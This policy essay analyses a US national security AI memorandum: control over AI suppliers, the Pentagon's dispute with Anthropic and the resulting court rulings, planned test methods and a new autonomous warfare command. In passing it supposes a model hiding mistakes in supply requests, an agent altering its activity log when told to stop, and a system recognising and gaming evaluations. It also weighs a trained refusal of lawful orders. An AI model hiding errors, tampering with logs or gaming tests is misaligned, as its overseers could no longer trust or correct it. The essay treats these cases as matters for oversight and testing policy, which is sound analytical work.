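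Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz assess the memorandum separately in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, takes "steerable" to mean that a system can be steered to the commander's intent, and "controllable" to mean that it can be controlled when it drifts. This is a sensible way to apply the terms, but the definition refers only to "a given set of objectives", which a general, a programmer or an intruder could supply. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change from the Biden memorandum.

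### Control over the machine and control over its maker

The paragraph that lists the four qualities also requires agencies to keep companies from interfering, so control there includes both correcting the AI and preventing interference by its supplier. Agencies must ensure that no commercial entity or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

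The second meaning has a military purpose, because commanders can't plan an operation around a system that somebody else may turn off. A company with a remote off switch could use it during a contract dispute, and an enemy who broke into the company could use it during a battle.

A model's developer may be the first to discover that it is misaligned, because the developer has the training records and hears about failures from other customers. Suppose a developer finds that its model hides mistakes in supply requests. It could withdraw the model from commercial customers within hours. But if the model handled 200 requests a day at a military headquarters and approval for a correction took ten days, it would process another 2,000 requests before it could be corrected.

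It is also unclear how much approval would help. According to Nguyen's summary, a company needs approval to disable, degrade or modify a system. But the memorandum's wording provides for approval only of modifications, so a company apparently cannot keep the ability to disable a system even with permission. Agencies could avoid most of the danger by requiring suppliers to report serious flaws within a day and giving a named official the power to stop the system immediately. The memorandum allows these measures but does not require them.

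The memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, to the extent the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes that include testing. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) tells the law firm's clients that the memorandum's policies will probably become contract requirements.

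### The dispute with Anthropic

Nguyen traces the rule against supplier interference to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company would not drop contract terms that barred the use of its model Claude in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Hegseth's January strategy had ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts within 180 days. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Hegseth said only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products. He declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts, although many agencies continued to use Claude.

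The Pentagon's best argument is that in a democracy, elected leaders and the officers who answer to them decide how to use force, within the law. Voters cannot remove a company's executives, yet a supplier that can forbid lawful missions gains influence over defense policy. Its restrictions might also surprise commanders during an operation.

Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance have different justifications. CNAS attributes the confrontation partly to differing views about how to deal with reliability and alignment problems in military use. On that view, the limit on autonomous weapons resembles a maximum load set by an aircraft's manufacturer, who may know better than the pilot what the wings can bear. The surveillance limit concerns human misuse, because a perfectly aligned model could carry out mass surveillance exactly as ordered. Technical knowledge gives a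 company a stronger claim to set the weapons limit than the surveillance limit. Nguyen argues that Congress should decide the limits on surveillance.

The courts have reached different results under different laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that in August a federal court in California ruled that one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

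The majority's reasoning is awkward for alignment, because developers align a model by influencing it. Taken broadly, it would apply to any company that trains a model and keeps correcting it.

A supplier can restrict a model's use through a contract, a remote switch or the model's training. The government can renegotiate a contract and can block a remote switch by running the model on its own isolated computers. But a refusal learned in training stays in the model wherever it runs. If Claude refused a lawful order to help guide an autonomous weapon, the Pentagon would call it misaligned, while Anthropic might say it was working as intended. The government could try to retrain the model, but CNAS warns that training aimed at one behavior can change others.

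Horowitz asks how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. One drawback would be having fewer models to check one another. CNAS considers such checks reliable only if the models are independent and similarly capable.

### Deadlines, tests and money

Trump's memorandum set two main deadlines. By 3 September 2026, officials were to revise Directive 3000.09, issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, complete a classified annex, and plan new computing facilities, including a test range for AI. By 3 October 2026, they were to produce a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, and a set of standard test methods.

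No public version of these documents appears to have been available by early December, but officials may still have met the deadlines. The annex is secret, and the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review the test methods before any publication.

The test methods matter most because they could turn the memorandum's adjectives into requirements a system can fail. A useful test would state what the testers do, which result counts as a failure and who can then stop the purchase. To check steerability, testers could take a supply planner trained to maximize tons delivered, tell it to keep hospitals stocked instead, and present cases where the two objectives conflict. If it still sent heavy cargo first, it would fail the test. To check controllability, they could order an agent to stop when stopping means missing its target, and see whether it does so without altering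 its activity log. A system that lacked these properties might still pass if it recognized the tests, so agencies would also need control evaluations.

Nguyen writes that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it", and expects the planned range and methods to provide those means. He says the approach requires both speed and safeguards. But the Pentagon has deeply cut the staff of its independent testing office, which would be an obvious choice to apply the new methods to weapons. Small Wars Journal (2026) finds the memorandum's enforcement weakest on civil liberties, where, unlike on assurance and acquisition, it creates no dedicated oversight.

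The memorandum directs agencies to prioritize research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability, but it does not specify an amount of funding, and some of the work depends on future appropriations. Hegseth's strategy promises "substantial resources" for computing infrastructure but does not mention alignment research. The Pentagon already funds some related work, such as DARPA's program to match algorithms to human decision-makers. CNAS wants DARPA, its intelligence counterpart IARPA and the National Science Foundation to fund more basic research on alignment. In support, it cites the administration's 2025 AI plan, which recommends investing in interpretability, control and robustness.

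### Incentives in the Autonomous Warfare Command

Whether officials insist on such tests will depend partly on what their superiors reward. Hegseth announced plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, describes its aim as fixing an acquisition system that lags behind technology. Each service will also set up a component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

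Vincent quotes the command's approved mission, which is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange". An armed force wins the cost exchange if, for example, its $20,000 drone makes the enemy fire a $1 million missile. The quoted mission contains no goal for reliability, human judgment or control. Other rules still apply, but officers tend to work hardest on what their commander measures. A developer who delays a delivery to investigate a system's odd behavior would hurt the command's record on speed and could not easily show that the delay had prevented a failure.

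Buying in bulk could also make careful testing cheaper per drone. If a test program costs $30 million, it adds $300,000 to the price of each drone in an order of 100, but only $3,000 in an order of 10,000. Testing also matters more for the larger order, because a single flaw in a shared model could affect every drone. One headquarters could set the same control requirements for all the services more easily than several separate drone programs could. It could also train specialists, since one of its first tasks is to direct the services on career fields for robotics.

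Congress may be able to influence these incentives when it considers the command's powers. It could, for example, require a control evaluation before the command buys more than a certain number of drones that run the same model. The officials setting up the command, Owen West and Max Strasiser, plan to confer with Congress about the command's acquisition powers by 31 December 2026. Their memo adds that if Congress passes no legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".
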